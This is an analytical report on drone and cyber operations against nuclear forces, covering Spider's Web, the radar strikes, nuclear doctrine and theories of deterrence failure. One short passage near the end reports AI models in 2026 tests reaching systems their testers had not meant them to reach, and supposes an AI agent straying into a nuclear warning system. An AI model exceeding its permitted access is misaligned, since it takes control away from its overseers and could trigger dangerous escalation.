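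Events in the autumn gave Chismon some support. In September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of fixes. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Defenders could in principle have closed them already, with or without AI, but many organisations had not. A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI had changed the risk for all of them.

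## Drone and cyber operations that have touched nuclear forces

Governments with nuclear weapons have long warned that they might use them in response to an attack on their nuclear forces, even a conventional one. Ukraine has attacked Russia's nuclear forces several times despite that warning. Its drones damaged a missile-warning radar in 2024 and destroyed about 11 nuclear-capable bombers in one day in 2025. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, and analysts disagree about why. There is much less evidence on cyber attacks, since there seems to be no confirmed public case of an intruder disrupting a nuclear command system.

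### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, Ukraine had smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from cargo trucks near the bases. The drones struck four air bases, two of them more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* adds that Ukrainian operatives launched the drones remotely. The operation took about 18 months to prepare.

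The main targets were the Tu-95, a Soviet-designed long-range propeller bomber, and the smaller Tu-22M3. Both can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia had used both to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* reports that 41 aircraft were hit, most of them "beyond repair". Other Ukrainian counts of destroyed aircraft are much lower. CSIS cites government sources who counted at least 13, and Foreign Affairs cites Ukrainian assessments of at least ten bombers.

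Several outside counts are closer to the lower Ukrainian figures. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) reports a senior NATO official's estimate. Militarnyi's *Operation Spider’s Web* reports a count that Schemes, an investigative project of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, made from satellite images. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) combines officials' statements with image analysis. *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025), by the Warsaw think tank OSW, uses video and satellite images. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues had almost a year to examine the evidence for *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026).

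| Source | Destroyed | Also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | most of 41 | the rest damaged |
| NATO official, in Novaya Gazeta Europe | 10 to 13 | about 40 damaged in all |
| Schemes, in Militarnyi | 13 | – |
| Liang | 7 Tu-95, 4 Tu-22M3, 1 transport plane | US officials' estimate of about 10 |
| Kristensen and colleagues | 7 Tu-95, 4 Tu-22M3 | 1 more Tu-95 damaged |
| OSW | no separate figure | 8 Tu-95 and 4 Tu-22M3 destroyed or damaged |

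The agreement among these counts is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because several rely on the same commercial satellite images. Images can also miss damage that leaves an aircraft standing. At one base, videos showed drones landing on two Tu-22M3s, but the defence intelligence company Janes could only class the aircraft as possibly damaged. The number of aircraft destroyed is therefore fairly certain, unlike the number damaged.

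Ukraine also claimed to have hit Tu-160s, Russia's most modern strategic bombers, and A-50 radar planes. Liang found no evidence that any Tu-160 was destroyed. CSIS's early count listed two A-50s as destroyed or damaged, but the losses Liang considered confirmed were all at two other bases. Foreign Affairs, again citing Ukrainian assessments, says that some damaged planes served nuclear command and control. If so, those planes were more sensitive targets than the bombers, but the only confirmed losses are bombers and a transport plane.

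The head of Ukraine's security service, Vasyl Malyuk, said the operation had eliminated 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. CSIS put the bomber fleet at 126, so the 11 confirmed losses come to about 9 per cent. Dividing all 41 aircraft by 126 gives 33 per cent, which may be roughly how Ukraine arrived at its figure. If so, it counted transport, tanker and radar planes as missile carriers, and damaged aircraft as eliminated.

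The loss was probably larger as a share of the bombers that could fly. If only half the fleet was airworthy and all 11 destroyed bombers were in that half, Russia lost about 17 per cent of its usable force. Nobody outside Russia knows how many of the 11 were airworthy, although Janes noted that the videos show one Tu-95 with a cruise missile under its wing. Russia no longer makes either type. In *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, Starchak (2025) estimated that replacing the seven Tu-95s with newer bombers would take at least seven years.

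### How far software guided the drones

Accounts differ on how the drones were guided. OSW says they took off autonomously and had AI-based guidance. CSIS says they found and struck their targets independently, using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. The Security Service of Ukraine, which ran the operation, describes a mixture of autonomous algorithms and manual control. Some drones lost their signal and then used AI to follow a route that people had planned.

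The security service is the best placed of the three to know, but it also had reason to advertise its technology. It says people chose the targets and steered the drones at least part of the time. It does not say how many drones continued without a signal, so software might have guided a few of them or dozens.

None of these accounts describes drones that adjusted to one another in flight, although CSIS has "swarms" in its title. Spider's Web was a mass drone attack in which some drones could complete their missions autonomously. CSIS points out that this degree of autonomy was not new, since anti-ship missiles can already detect and distinguish targets without outside direction.

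### The strikes on early-warning radars

A year earlier, Ukraine had attacked a more sensitive part of Russia's nuclear forces, the early-warning radars that detect incoming missiles and so help leaders decide whether a nuclear attack is under way. On 22 or 23 May 2024 (accounts differ on the date), Ukrainian drones struck the radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, reported that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars there. Another drone flew towards a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. A Ukrainian official told RFE/RL that the drone had flown 1,800 kilometres and hit the station, but the Arms Control Association found no evidence of damage.

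Ukraine may have had a conventional military reason for the Armavir strike. According to RFE/RL, the radars covered occupied Crimea, where Ukraine was attacking Russian forces. They are also part of the system that warns Russia of nuclear missiles, which makes Armavir a real example of entanglement. Russia has few ways to make up for a lost radar because, as Starchak notes, it has a limited number of warning satellites and no radars outside its own territory.

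Russian officials reacted more sharply to the radar strikes than they had to earlier attacks on bombers. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical" response and said the United States was underestimating how serious it might be. Russia was holding tactical nuclear exercises at the time, but they had begun before the Armavir strike. The United States was not noticeably deterred. It was then debating whether to let Ukraine use American weapons against military targets inside Russia, and it soon gave limited permission.

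### Drones over bases in western Europe

Unidentified drones have disturbed several nuclear bases in western Europe, though nobody has openly attacked one. Stassis (2026) reported in *US forces respond to unauthorized drone activity at RAF Lakenheath* that US Air Force security personnel had responded to drones over the base, in eastern England, in November. Lakenheath stored American nuclear bombs during the Cold War, and some analysts think the bombs returned in 2025, though neither the US nor the British government has confirmed this.

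A month earlier, American B-1B bombers had abruptly left RAF Fairford, in the west of England, amid concern about drones. In *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters Highlighted By B-1B's Sudden Retreat*, Trevithick (2026) used the episode to argue for protecting aircraft parked in the open. The B-1B no longer carries nuclear weapons, but some B-52s do, and Fairford has hosted B-52s on deterrence missions. The departure suggests that drones can affect where bombers operate without damaging any aircraft.

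In November 2025, officials reported drones over Kleine-Brogel in Belgium and Volkel in the Netherlands, two air bases where analysts believe the United States keeps nuclear bombs. Dutch troops fired at the drones over Volkel but recovered no wreckage. In December, French authorities reported drones over Île Longue, the home port of France's nuclear missile submarines.

These reports come from trained personnel, which makes them more credible than many of the airport sightings of autumn 2025. Still, no government has publicly proved who, if anyone, was flying drones over the nuclear bases. A hobbyist's drone might look the same from the ground as one flown by a spy or by a saboteur preparing an attack. The incidents are also weak tests of nuclear deterrence, because no attack took place and there is little basis for saying that deterrence failed.

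### Cyber operations against nuclear command

In the best-documented security failure in this area, contractors posted sensitive files on a public procurement site run by Russia's defence ministry. Liang recounts how the Danish outlet Danwatch and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* studied two million documents from the site. The sensitive files included blueprints for missile silos and bunkers, and contractors were still posting such files in September 2024. These documents could help someone plan an attack, but nobody broke into a system, altered an order or blinded a sensor.

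Hackers have breached organisations that work on nuclear weapons. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence breached the network of the US Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration maintains American warheads. The department said the malware had reached only business networks, not operational systems.

In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many North Korean test launches failed in those years. New missiles often fail without sabotage, and the newspaper could not establish how many of the failures, if any, the United States had caused.

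Even a system's owner can have trouble telling a fault from an attack. In October 2010, the US Air Force lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for less than an hour. Investigators blamed a hardware fault. If it had happened during a confrontation with Russia, officers would have had to consider sabotage before they knew the cause.

The lack of confirmed cyber intrusions is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A government that discovered an intruder in its command system would have good reasons to keep quiet, and so would the intruder. By contrast, anyone who buys satellite images can see a burnt-out bomber. The public record therefore probably understates cyber operations more than drone attacks.

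### The declared nuclear thresholds

President Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine in November 2024, six months after the radar strikes and six months before Spider's Web. *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text, lists five conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on critical state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Another is reliable information about a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that cross the Russian border. These include unmanned aircraft.

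The 2020 doctrine already contained a condition similar to the one on disrupting nuclear forces, and it was in force when Ukraine struck the radars. The condition on massive launches is broader than its predecessor, which covered only ballistic missiles. Neither condition obliges Russia to act, because under the doctrine they "enable the possibility" of nuclear use and the president makes the decision.

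Comparing the conditions with what Ukraine did gives some odd results:

| Ukrainian operation | Disrupts the nuclear response? | Massive launch across the border? |
|---|---|---|
| Radar strikes, May 2024 | arguably, in part | no, and not yet a condition |
| Spider's Web, June 2025 | disputed | no, the drones took off inside Russia |
| Mass drone attacks, November 2026 | no, mostly industrial targets | arguably, on many nights |

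CSIS considers that Spider's Web met the doctrine's condition on disrupting the nuclear response, but Starchak thinks the losses were not critical to Russia's ability to retaliate. If Starchak is right, the attack met neither that condition nor the one on massive launches. The routine attacks of late 2026 came closer to meeting the condition on massive launches. Russia claimed to have shot down 1,441 drones in a single night that November, though the doctrine does not define "massive".

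American policy is also broad about what could prompt nuclear use. The US Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples are attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The review does not restrict these to particular weapons, so a drone raid or a cyber attack could qualify if it did enough damage. Under the review, the United States deliberately keeps "some ambiguity" about what would trigger a nuclear response.

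The review also promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserves the right to adjust the promise as non-nuclear weapons develop. Unless adjusted, the promise would cover an attacker in Ukraine's position.

Later administrations kept the main points. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (2022), a factsheet on the Biden administration's review, states that nuclear weapons deter "all forms of strategic attack". In March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that he planned no new formal review and thought the 2018 declaratory policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reported that Colby and the commander of US nuclear forces confirmed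 in August that the policy would not change.

### How Russia responded

Russia said little in the first days after Spider's Web. Its defence ministry claimed to have repelled some of the attacks but acknowledged that aircraft had caught fire at two bases. On 4 June Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation, and the foreign ministry's spokesperson accused the West of helping Ukraine. After a call with Putin, President Trump said the Russian leader "will have to respond" (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*). Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg warned that risk levels were "going way up", because nobody knows what a country will do after an attack on its nuclear forces.

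Russia responded with conventional weapons. On 6 June it fired more than 400 drones and some 45 missiles at Ukraine, which its defence ministry described as retaliation for Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But Russia had launched 472 drones on the night before Spider's Web, so it is hard to say how much of the 6 June attack was retaliation.

Russia also moved its bombers. Kristensen and colleagues found in satellite images that most Tu-95s had gathered at one base in the Russian Far East, while the Tu-160s had scattered. They did not report any nuclear alert connected with the raid. CSIS, writing in the first days after the raid, saw no public sign of a change in nuclear posture.

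Russia's nuclear threats did not stop altogether. Schneider (2026), in *Russia’s May 2026 Nuclear Exercise*, described a nuclear exercise, missile tests, a bomber patrol near NATO territory and another strike near Kyiv with the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads. He interprets these as attempts to intimidate the West. They came about a year after Spider's Web, so they are weak evidence that Russia was giving a delayed response to it.

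Ukraine kept attacking Russian bombers. It had damaged Tu-95s in 2022 and destroyed Tu-22M3s in 2023, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers* later reported two more Tu-95s lost within six weeks.

### Why Russia held back

Foreign Affairs treats the raid as a defeat for nuclear deterrence. Russia had insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, and Ukraine attacked them anyway. Starchak provides some evidence that Russia had relied on this threat. He writes that Russia had built no shelters for the bombers mainly because its military planners thought the risk of a nuclear response made an attack unlikely.

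The argument is convincing on that narrow point, since the threat did not protect the bombers. But Russia also uses its nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack and to keep NATO out of the war. No nuclear attack occurred and NATO stayed out, though the raid is not evidence of whether nuclear weapons were the reason.

Other analysts doubt that Russia ever meant the thresholds literally. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish research institute PISM interpreted the 2024 text as an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine, and did not think it made nuclear use in this war more likely. Starchak similarly argues that the doctrine is aimed at the United States. The doctrine lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles.

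CSIS describes a pattern that fits this reading. Russia reacted mildly when Ukraine hit nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones, but more forcefully when it saw Western involvement. In November 2024, for example, it fired an Oreshnik at Ukraine after Ukraine used Western missiles against targets in Russia. But almost anything Russia does is compatible with a deliberately vague threat. If it had responded to Spider's Web with a nuclear test, the same analysts could have said that Russia had kept the threat vague to allow it.

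A simpler explanation is that Russia lost too little. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, with 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and only about 200 at bomber bases. Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, so destroying them on the ground destroyed no deployed warheads, as far as anyone knows. Even if each of the seven Tu-95s could carry the maximum 16 cruise missiles, Russia lost the means to deliver at most 112 weapons, about 6 per cent of the deployed total. Its missiles in silos and submarines were still ready to launch within minutes.

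Russia had other reasons for restraint. According to Starchak, long-range bombers had in practice become conventional weapons, which made them legitimate targets for Ukraine. The NATO official quoted by Novaya Gazeta Europe linked the destroyed aircraft to more than 3,000 cruise missiles fired at Ukraine. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators also met in Istanbul the day after the raid, and Putin was trying to stay on good terms with Trump. Using a nuclear weapon would have risked that relationship and Russia's ties to China for a doubtful military gain.

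These explanations are compatible, and the small loss and the bombers' conventional role together seem enough to explain Russia's response. But the explanations imply different risks for the next attack. If the size of the loss mattered most, a raid that sank missile submarines in port would be far more dangerous than Spider's Web. If Western involvement matters most, an attack with American missiles could be riskier than a larger one with Ukrainian drones.

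Russia objected more strongly to the radar strikes than to earlier attacks on bombers, even though the physical damage was modest. It may have done so because radars matter more to nuclear command, or because it blamed the United States. Both were true, so it is impossible to tell from this case which explains the stronger objection.

### What a case without nuclear escalation can show

Spider's Web showed that a conventional attack on nuclear forces does not automatically lead to nuclear war. Before June 2025, a cautious government could not have been sure of that for an attack of this size. Starchak goes further and concludes that such attacks "will not provoke a nuclear response" within a local conventional war, but the evidence shows only that they have not done so thus far.

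One case provides little evidence about the risk. Suppose someone thinks a raid of this kind is equally likely to have a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use. One raid without nuclear use should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50 to only about 55 per cent, because that outcome was likely either way. Ten independent raids with the same outcome would raise it to about 89 per cent.

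Ukraine's attacks on bombers and radars were not independent tests of how Russia would respond, because they took place in one war, under one Russian leader, and each later attack came after Russia had tolerated earlier ones. Ukraine presumably also avoided the attacks it thought most likely to bring a nuclear response, so those it carried out may have been less risky than the average attack it could have made.

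Spider's Web was also easier for Russia to interpret because Ukraine claimed responsibility at once, has no nuclear weapons with which to follow up, and had been fighting a full-scale war with Russia for more than three years. An unclaimed attack on American or Chinese bombers during a crisis would have none of these features.

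## Theories of how these capabilities could weaken deterrence

Drones and cyber attacks could weaken nuclear deterrence mainly by making a government doubt that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate, or by leading it to misread what a rival is doing. For the largest nuclear powers, misreading seems the more likely danger, because their submarines are very hard to find and warning systems have already produced false alarms. Some theorists think the same tools could make nuclear war less likely by giving governments milder ways to fight and better defences.

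No crisis has tested these theories properly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, part of the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, Horowitz (2026) finds logical arguments on both sides of the debate about AI but too little evidence to settle it. The two sides disagree mostly about premises, such as how many weapons would survive an attack and how a frightened leader would behave.

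### When striking first looks safer

Suppose a government in a crisis believes that its rival will launch a nuclear attack with probability p. Let D2 be the damage it would suffer if the rival struck first. If it strikes first itself, it destroys some of the rival's weapons and suffers a smaller amount of damage, D1, from those that survive. Waiting has an expected cost of p × D2, so striking first looks better when

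p > D1 ÷ D2

If D1 is 80 and D2 is 100, the government would have to think an attack more than 80 per cent likely before it saw an advantage in striking first. If drones and cyber attacks could disable half the weapons that would otherwise have survived, D1 would fall to 40 and the threshold to 40 per cent. A rival that knows the threshold has fallen has more reason to fear an attack, so its own p rises.

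The condition leaves out the people killed on the other side, and it assumes that the government can only attack or wait, when it might also negotiate or move its weapons.

Horowitz describes how attackers might reduce D1. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers continuously, and sensors in narrow stretches of sea, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. In the roundtable's *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin add that an attacker might expect its rival to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even one that had badly damaged the rival's nuclear forces. Russia's restraint after Operation Spider's Web could encourage that belief, although Russia lost only a small part of its force.

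The best reply to these theories is that large nuclear forces don't depend on any one type of weapon. A country might have 500 warheads, with 100 for its bombers and 400 split evenly among five submarines at sea. A drone raid that destroyed every bomber would leave 400 warheads. If the attacker also sank four of the submarines, 80 warheads would remain, enough to destroy dozens of cities. Even if the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, independent of the others, at least one would survive about 41 per cent of the time.

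Horowitz doubts that attackers could do nearly that well. Underwater drones are small and carry little power, communication under water is difficult, and tracking submarines would take a very large number of sensors. On land, an attacker has to hit a launcher as well as find it. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes that a missile might take to arrive. An armed drone already overhead would avoid that delay, but it would have to survive in the rival's airspace.

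The argument is stronger for small forces. If a country has 20 mobile launchers and no submarines at sea, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would leave two on average, and would destroy all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) thinks that it might take little to push a state like North Korea to strike first. She points to a 2022 North Korean law that threatens pre-emptive nuclear use if leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

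A government's fear that drones could find its submarines can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. Trinkunas and Lin expect states that feel vulnerable to consider launching on warning, before any enemy missile has landed, or giving field commanders authority to fire. Both changes make an accident more likely.

### Attacks on shared systems

James Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019) argues that the entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems could lead one side to damage the other's nuclear command system while attacking the systems that direct its conventional forces, even if neither side wanted a nuclear advantage. Acton calls this an "incidental attack". The United States increasingly uses the same satellites, radars and radio links for nuclear and conventional operations, and Russia and China probably do too. American cost-cutting after the Cold War left fewer backups. Cyber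 weapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles can threaten more of this equipment than before, and all three countries are developing plans to attack an enemy's conventional command systems.

*Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) concentrates on equipment in space or far from the fighting. Its abstract lists three sources of pressure to escalate. All three could arise if, for example, Russia disabled an American satellite that detects missile launches so that Russian conventional missiles could get past NATO's defences.

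| Source of pressure | What American leaders might think |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted warning | "Russia is blinding us because it is about to use nuclear weapons." |
| Damage-limitation window | "If this becomes a nuclear war, we will soon be unable to limit the damage, so we must act now." |
| Crisis instability | "We may lose our nuclear forces unless we use them." |

New weapons could make incidental attacks more tempting. Acton notes that warning satellites would probably be the best existing means of detecting the launch of long-range conventional gliders, which are fast, manoeuvring weapons released from rockets. If the United States deployed such gliders, Russia could use satellites that had previously served only its nuclear forces to detect a conventional attack, which would give the United States a new reason to attack those satellites.

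*Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) disputes the last step, from a damaged system to a nuclear launch. It argues that most versions of the theory depend on a false choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them. A leader usually has other options, such as dispersing the weapons or seeking a ceasefire. Firing the missiles could also be worse than losing them, because it could bring the devastating retaliation that the leader most fears.

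This reply to the claim about crisis instability is persuasive, but it is less persuasive about misinterpreted warning, because a leader who wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack has begun is not firing only to avoid losing weapons. In the first-strike condition, the mistake raises p, possibly to nearly 100 per cent.

Kroenig and Massa also examine the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the India-Pakistan rivalry, and find that states used or threatened systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing nuclear escalation. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and the Cold War superpowers never fought each other in a large conventional war. Acton's theory is about a war in which two nuclear powers attack each other's command systems for days or weeks. The cases are good evidence that merely owning such systems is tolerable, but weaker evidence about what would happen in that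 kind of war.

Schneider accepts part of each position. She argues that the danger depends on how a state has arranged its network of sensors, weapons and command posts:

| | A few large hubs | Many small, well-connected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | greatest risk of deliberate nuclear use | most resilient, but costly and least efficient |
| Nuclear and conventional systems entangled | greatest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | greatest risk of accidental nuclear use |

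An attacker who can cripple a network that serves only nuclear forces by hitting one hub may see an opportunity for a deliberate first strike. If a hub serves both nuclear and conventional forces, an enemy may attack it for conventional reasons and cause inadvertent escalation. A network with many parts is harder to cripple but also harder to understand, so a small fault or intrusion may have unexpected effects.

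These hypotheses, which are not measured risks, help explain why the entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems can protect a warning system as well as endanger it. Schneider writes that the United States once relied on a few specialised satellites to warn of missile launches. It now combines data from many nuclear and conventional sensors, so losing one matters less, but the centres that process the data have become the weak points.

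Military doctrine also affects the risk. Acton argues that NATO's small forces near the Baltic states would need rapid reinforcement if Russia attacked, and that the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time. A larger NATO force would reduce the need for those strikes, but Russia would see it as provocative.

### False alarms and unknown attackers

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false and reported a malfunction to his superiors. A cyber attack could cause a similar false alarm, either deliberately or by accident while the intruder was trying to do something else.

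How seriously officers should take an alarm depends on how likely they thought an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and has a known daily rate of false alarms.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day, before the alarm | Chance of a false alarm if no attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
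| Severe crisis | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| Severe crisis, with an intruder causing false alarms | 5% | 5% | 51% |

On an ordinary day, an officer who assumes an alarm is a malfunction will usually be right. In a severe crisis, the same alarm is almost certainly real unless someone has tampered with the system. With an intruder in the system, as in the last row, the alarm has only about an even chance of being real, but officers who don't know about the intruder will treat it as nearly certain. Officers who wrongly suspect an intruder will underestimate the chance that the alarm is real and may dismiss a real attack.

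For this reason, Schneider thinks attacks on trust in data are more dangerous than attacks that shut equipment down. Officers know something is wrong when a screen goes dead, but if they discover that data has been manipulated, they may distrust everything the system reports, including reassuring information. She considers this kind of attack more likely to succeed than one on central command posts, which are hard to reach.

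Schneider's argument depends on leaders acting on bad information. She acknowledges that evidence from war games and past false alarms suggests people are cautious about nuclear warnings. A state can also check satellite reports against radar data. A single intruder would find it hard to deceive both systems, though less hard if one centre processed the data from both.

Uncertainty about who attacked weakens deterrence by punishment. It also means that during a confrontation between two nuclear powers, a third country could damage one of them and expect it to blame the other.

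Anonymity is less useful to an attacker who wants concessions, because demanding them reveals something the attacker values and gives the victim something to threaten. This argument works well for blackmail but does not cover an attacker who only wants to cause damage or start a conflict between others.

### Less time and fewer people

AI could speed up conventional war by finding targets, coordinating weapons and advising commanders faster than people can. Horowitz explains that a government afraid of losing a war within hours, or of losing its leaders in the first attack, may then adopt launch on warning for its nuclear weapons or delegate authority to fire them.

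But AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose an enemy missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 minutes to confirm the attack, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes 8. That leaves the leader 7 minutes. If AI cuts confirmation to 4 minutes, the leader has 13. If faster missiles then cut the flight to 15 minutes, the leader has only 3, even with the AI. Leaders would gain time overall only if AI saved more minutes than faster missiles removed.

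Extra minutes help little if people simply accept the machine's answer. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored equipment with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to mention and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after wrongly trusting the system's identification of them.

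Nuclear warning would be especially hard for AI, because developers would have to train it on simulated attacks. Horowitz expects trust in such systems to go through three stages: overconfidence, then excessive distrust after failures, and finally a more accurate view. He thinks overconfidence is the most dangerous stage for strategic stability. An officer in Petrov's position could trust a system over his own judgement because it had worked well in exercises.

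Horowitz's main counterargument is that militaries have strong reasons not to delegate nuclear decisions to machines, because they want weapons that work and leaders dislike losing control over escalation. He argues that the temptation to automate depends mostly on a state's confidence in its second-strike forces. Trust in its submarines lets a state keep people in charge, but a state that fears a surprise attack may accept a less reliable machine. Autocrats may also be tempted to automate because they fear that officers could refuse orders or join a coup.

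The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine. By most accounts, if its Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Horowitz notes disagreement about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In principle, such a system could give leaders less reason to act on a doubtful warning, since they would know that retaliation was assured, but it would also make a false detection more dangerous.

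States may delegate cyber operations to AI sooner than they delegate nuclear launches. During tests in 2026, AI models entered outside systems that their testers had not meant them to reach. In wartime, an AI agent ordered to disable an air-defence network could similarly enter a connected nuclear warning system by accident. The country that owned the system might believe the intrusion was deliberate.

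### Threats that a government cannot reveal

The ability to disable a rival's nuclear command system with a cyber attack is much more useful for winning a war than for preventing one. A nuclear power can let its enemies count its missiles, because knowing about a missile does little to stop it. Cyber attacks, however, depend on flaws that the victim hasn't noticed. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) reports that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws within weeks of its discovery. If a government proves that it can disable a rival's command system, the rival can repair the weakness, but without proof the threat looks like a bluff.

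The danger is that the two sides in a crisis may hold different beliefs about whether one of them could retaliate. Suppose country A wants an island that it values at 50, and would lose 100 if country B retaliated with nuclear weapons. Both sides think there is a 90 per cent chance that B would manage to retaliate. A's expected loss is 90, more than the island is worth, so it backs down. Then A's hackers get into B's command system, and A concludes that the chance has fallen to 30 per cent. Its expected loss is now 30, so it stands firm. B still thinks the chance is 90 per cent and also stands firm, expecting A to back down.

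A could prevent the collision by telling B about the intrusion, but B would then remove A's hackers. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore consider a hidden intrusion more dangerous than one the victim discovers. They think a victim that discovers an intrusion might recognise that its position has weakened and compromise, whereas many other theorists fear it will rush to use its own weapons.

There is some evidence, though not much, that states have pursued such capabilities. Gartzke and Lindsay discuss Canopy Wing, an American programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War. The purported plans included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders. They appear to have been meant to support a strike with other weapons, since an enemy disrupted in this way would eventually recover.

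The main objection is that a cautious attacker would not trust the 30 per cent figure. It cannot fully test its intrusion without risking discovery, and B may have backup links that the hackers never found. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to these systems. If A's leaders thought the intrusion had an even chance of failing, they would put the probability of retaliation at 60 per cent, and the expected loss of 60 would still exceed the value of the island. The argument therefore applies only to an attacker who is skilled enough to get in and confident enough to gamble on the result. Such attackers are probably rare, but one could be enough to cause a war.

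AI might reduce the need to keep methods of cyber attack secret. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that cyber operations have lacked strategic weight largely because people could not produce and replace attacks quickly enough. If hackers need two years to replace an exposed route into a network and the defender needs a month to close it, a government that reveals the route to make a threat soon loses the means to carry it out. If AI agents could find a new route every week, the government could reveal one and still pose a credible threat.

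Several of these writers work for companies that sell AI or security services. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can do this against a nuclear command system. If it could, cyber threats would become more useful for deterrence, but every nuclear power would also have more reason to doubt its own controls.

### Wider access and the question of mass destruction

Much of deterrence theory developed around two superpowers. Trinkunas and Lin argue that the spread of these technologies makes that model less useful. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which gives 36 possible pairs. If ten other countries could damage nuclear forces with drones or cyber attacks, that would add 90 pairs, each including one nuclear power. Most pairs would never come close to war, but a nuclear power would have more possible attackers to consider if one of its radars were damaged.

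Non-state groups are harder than states to deter by punishment because many have no territory or industry to threaten. A group that could fly drones into a bomber base might also welcome a war between countries that suspected each other of the attack.

Gartzke and Lindsay are sceptical that cyber attacks give the weak much power over the strong. They note that stronger states spent years preparing the attacks on Iran's centrifuges and Ukraine's grid, and that the victims were weaker. Since they wrote, AI agents have become able to carry out long intrusions, which has reduced the skill required. Cheap drones have also let Ukraine damage a much stronger country. But Ukraine is a state with a large army and foreign support, so its success is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

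The analyst Zak Kallenborn has argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. He reasons that one person could release thousands of armed drones, and that drones that cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians could kill large numbers of both. Classifying swarms this way would strengthen the case for treaties and export controls.

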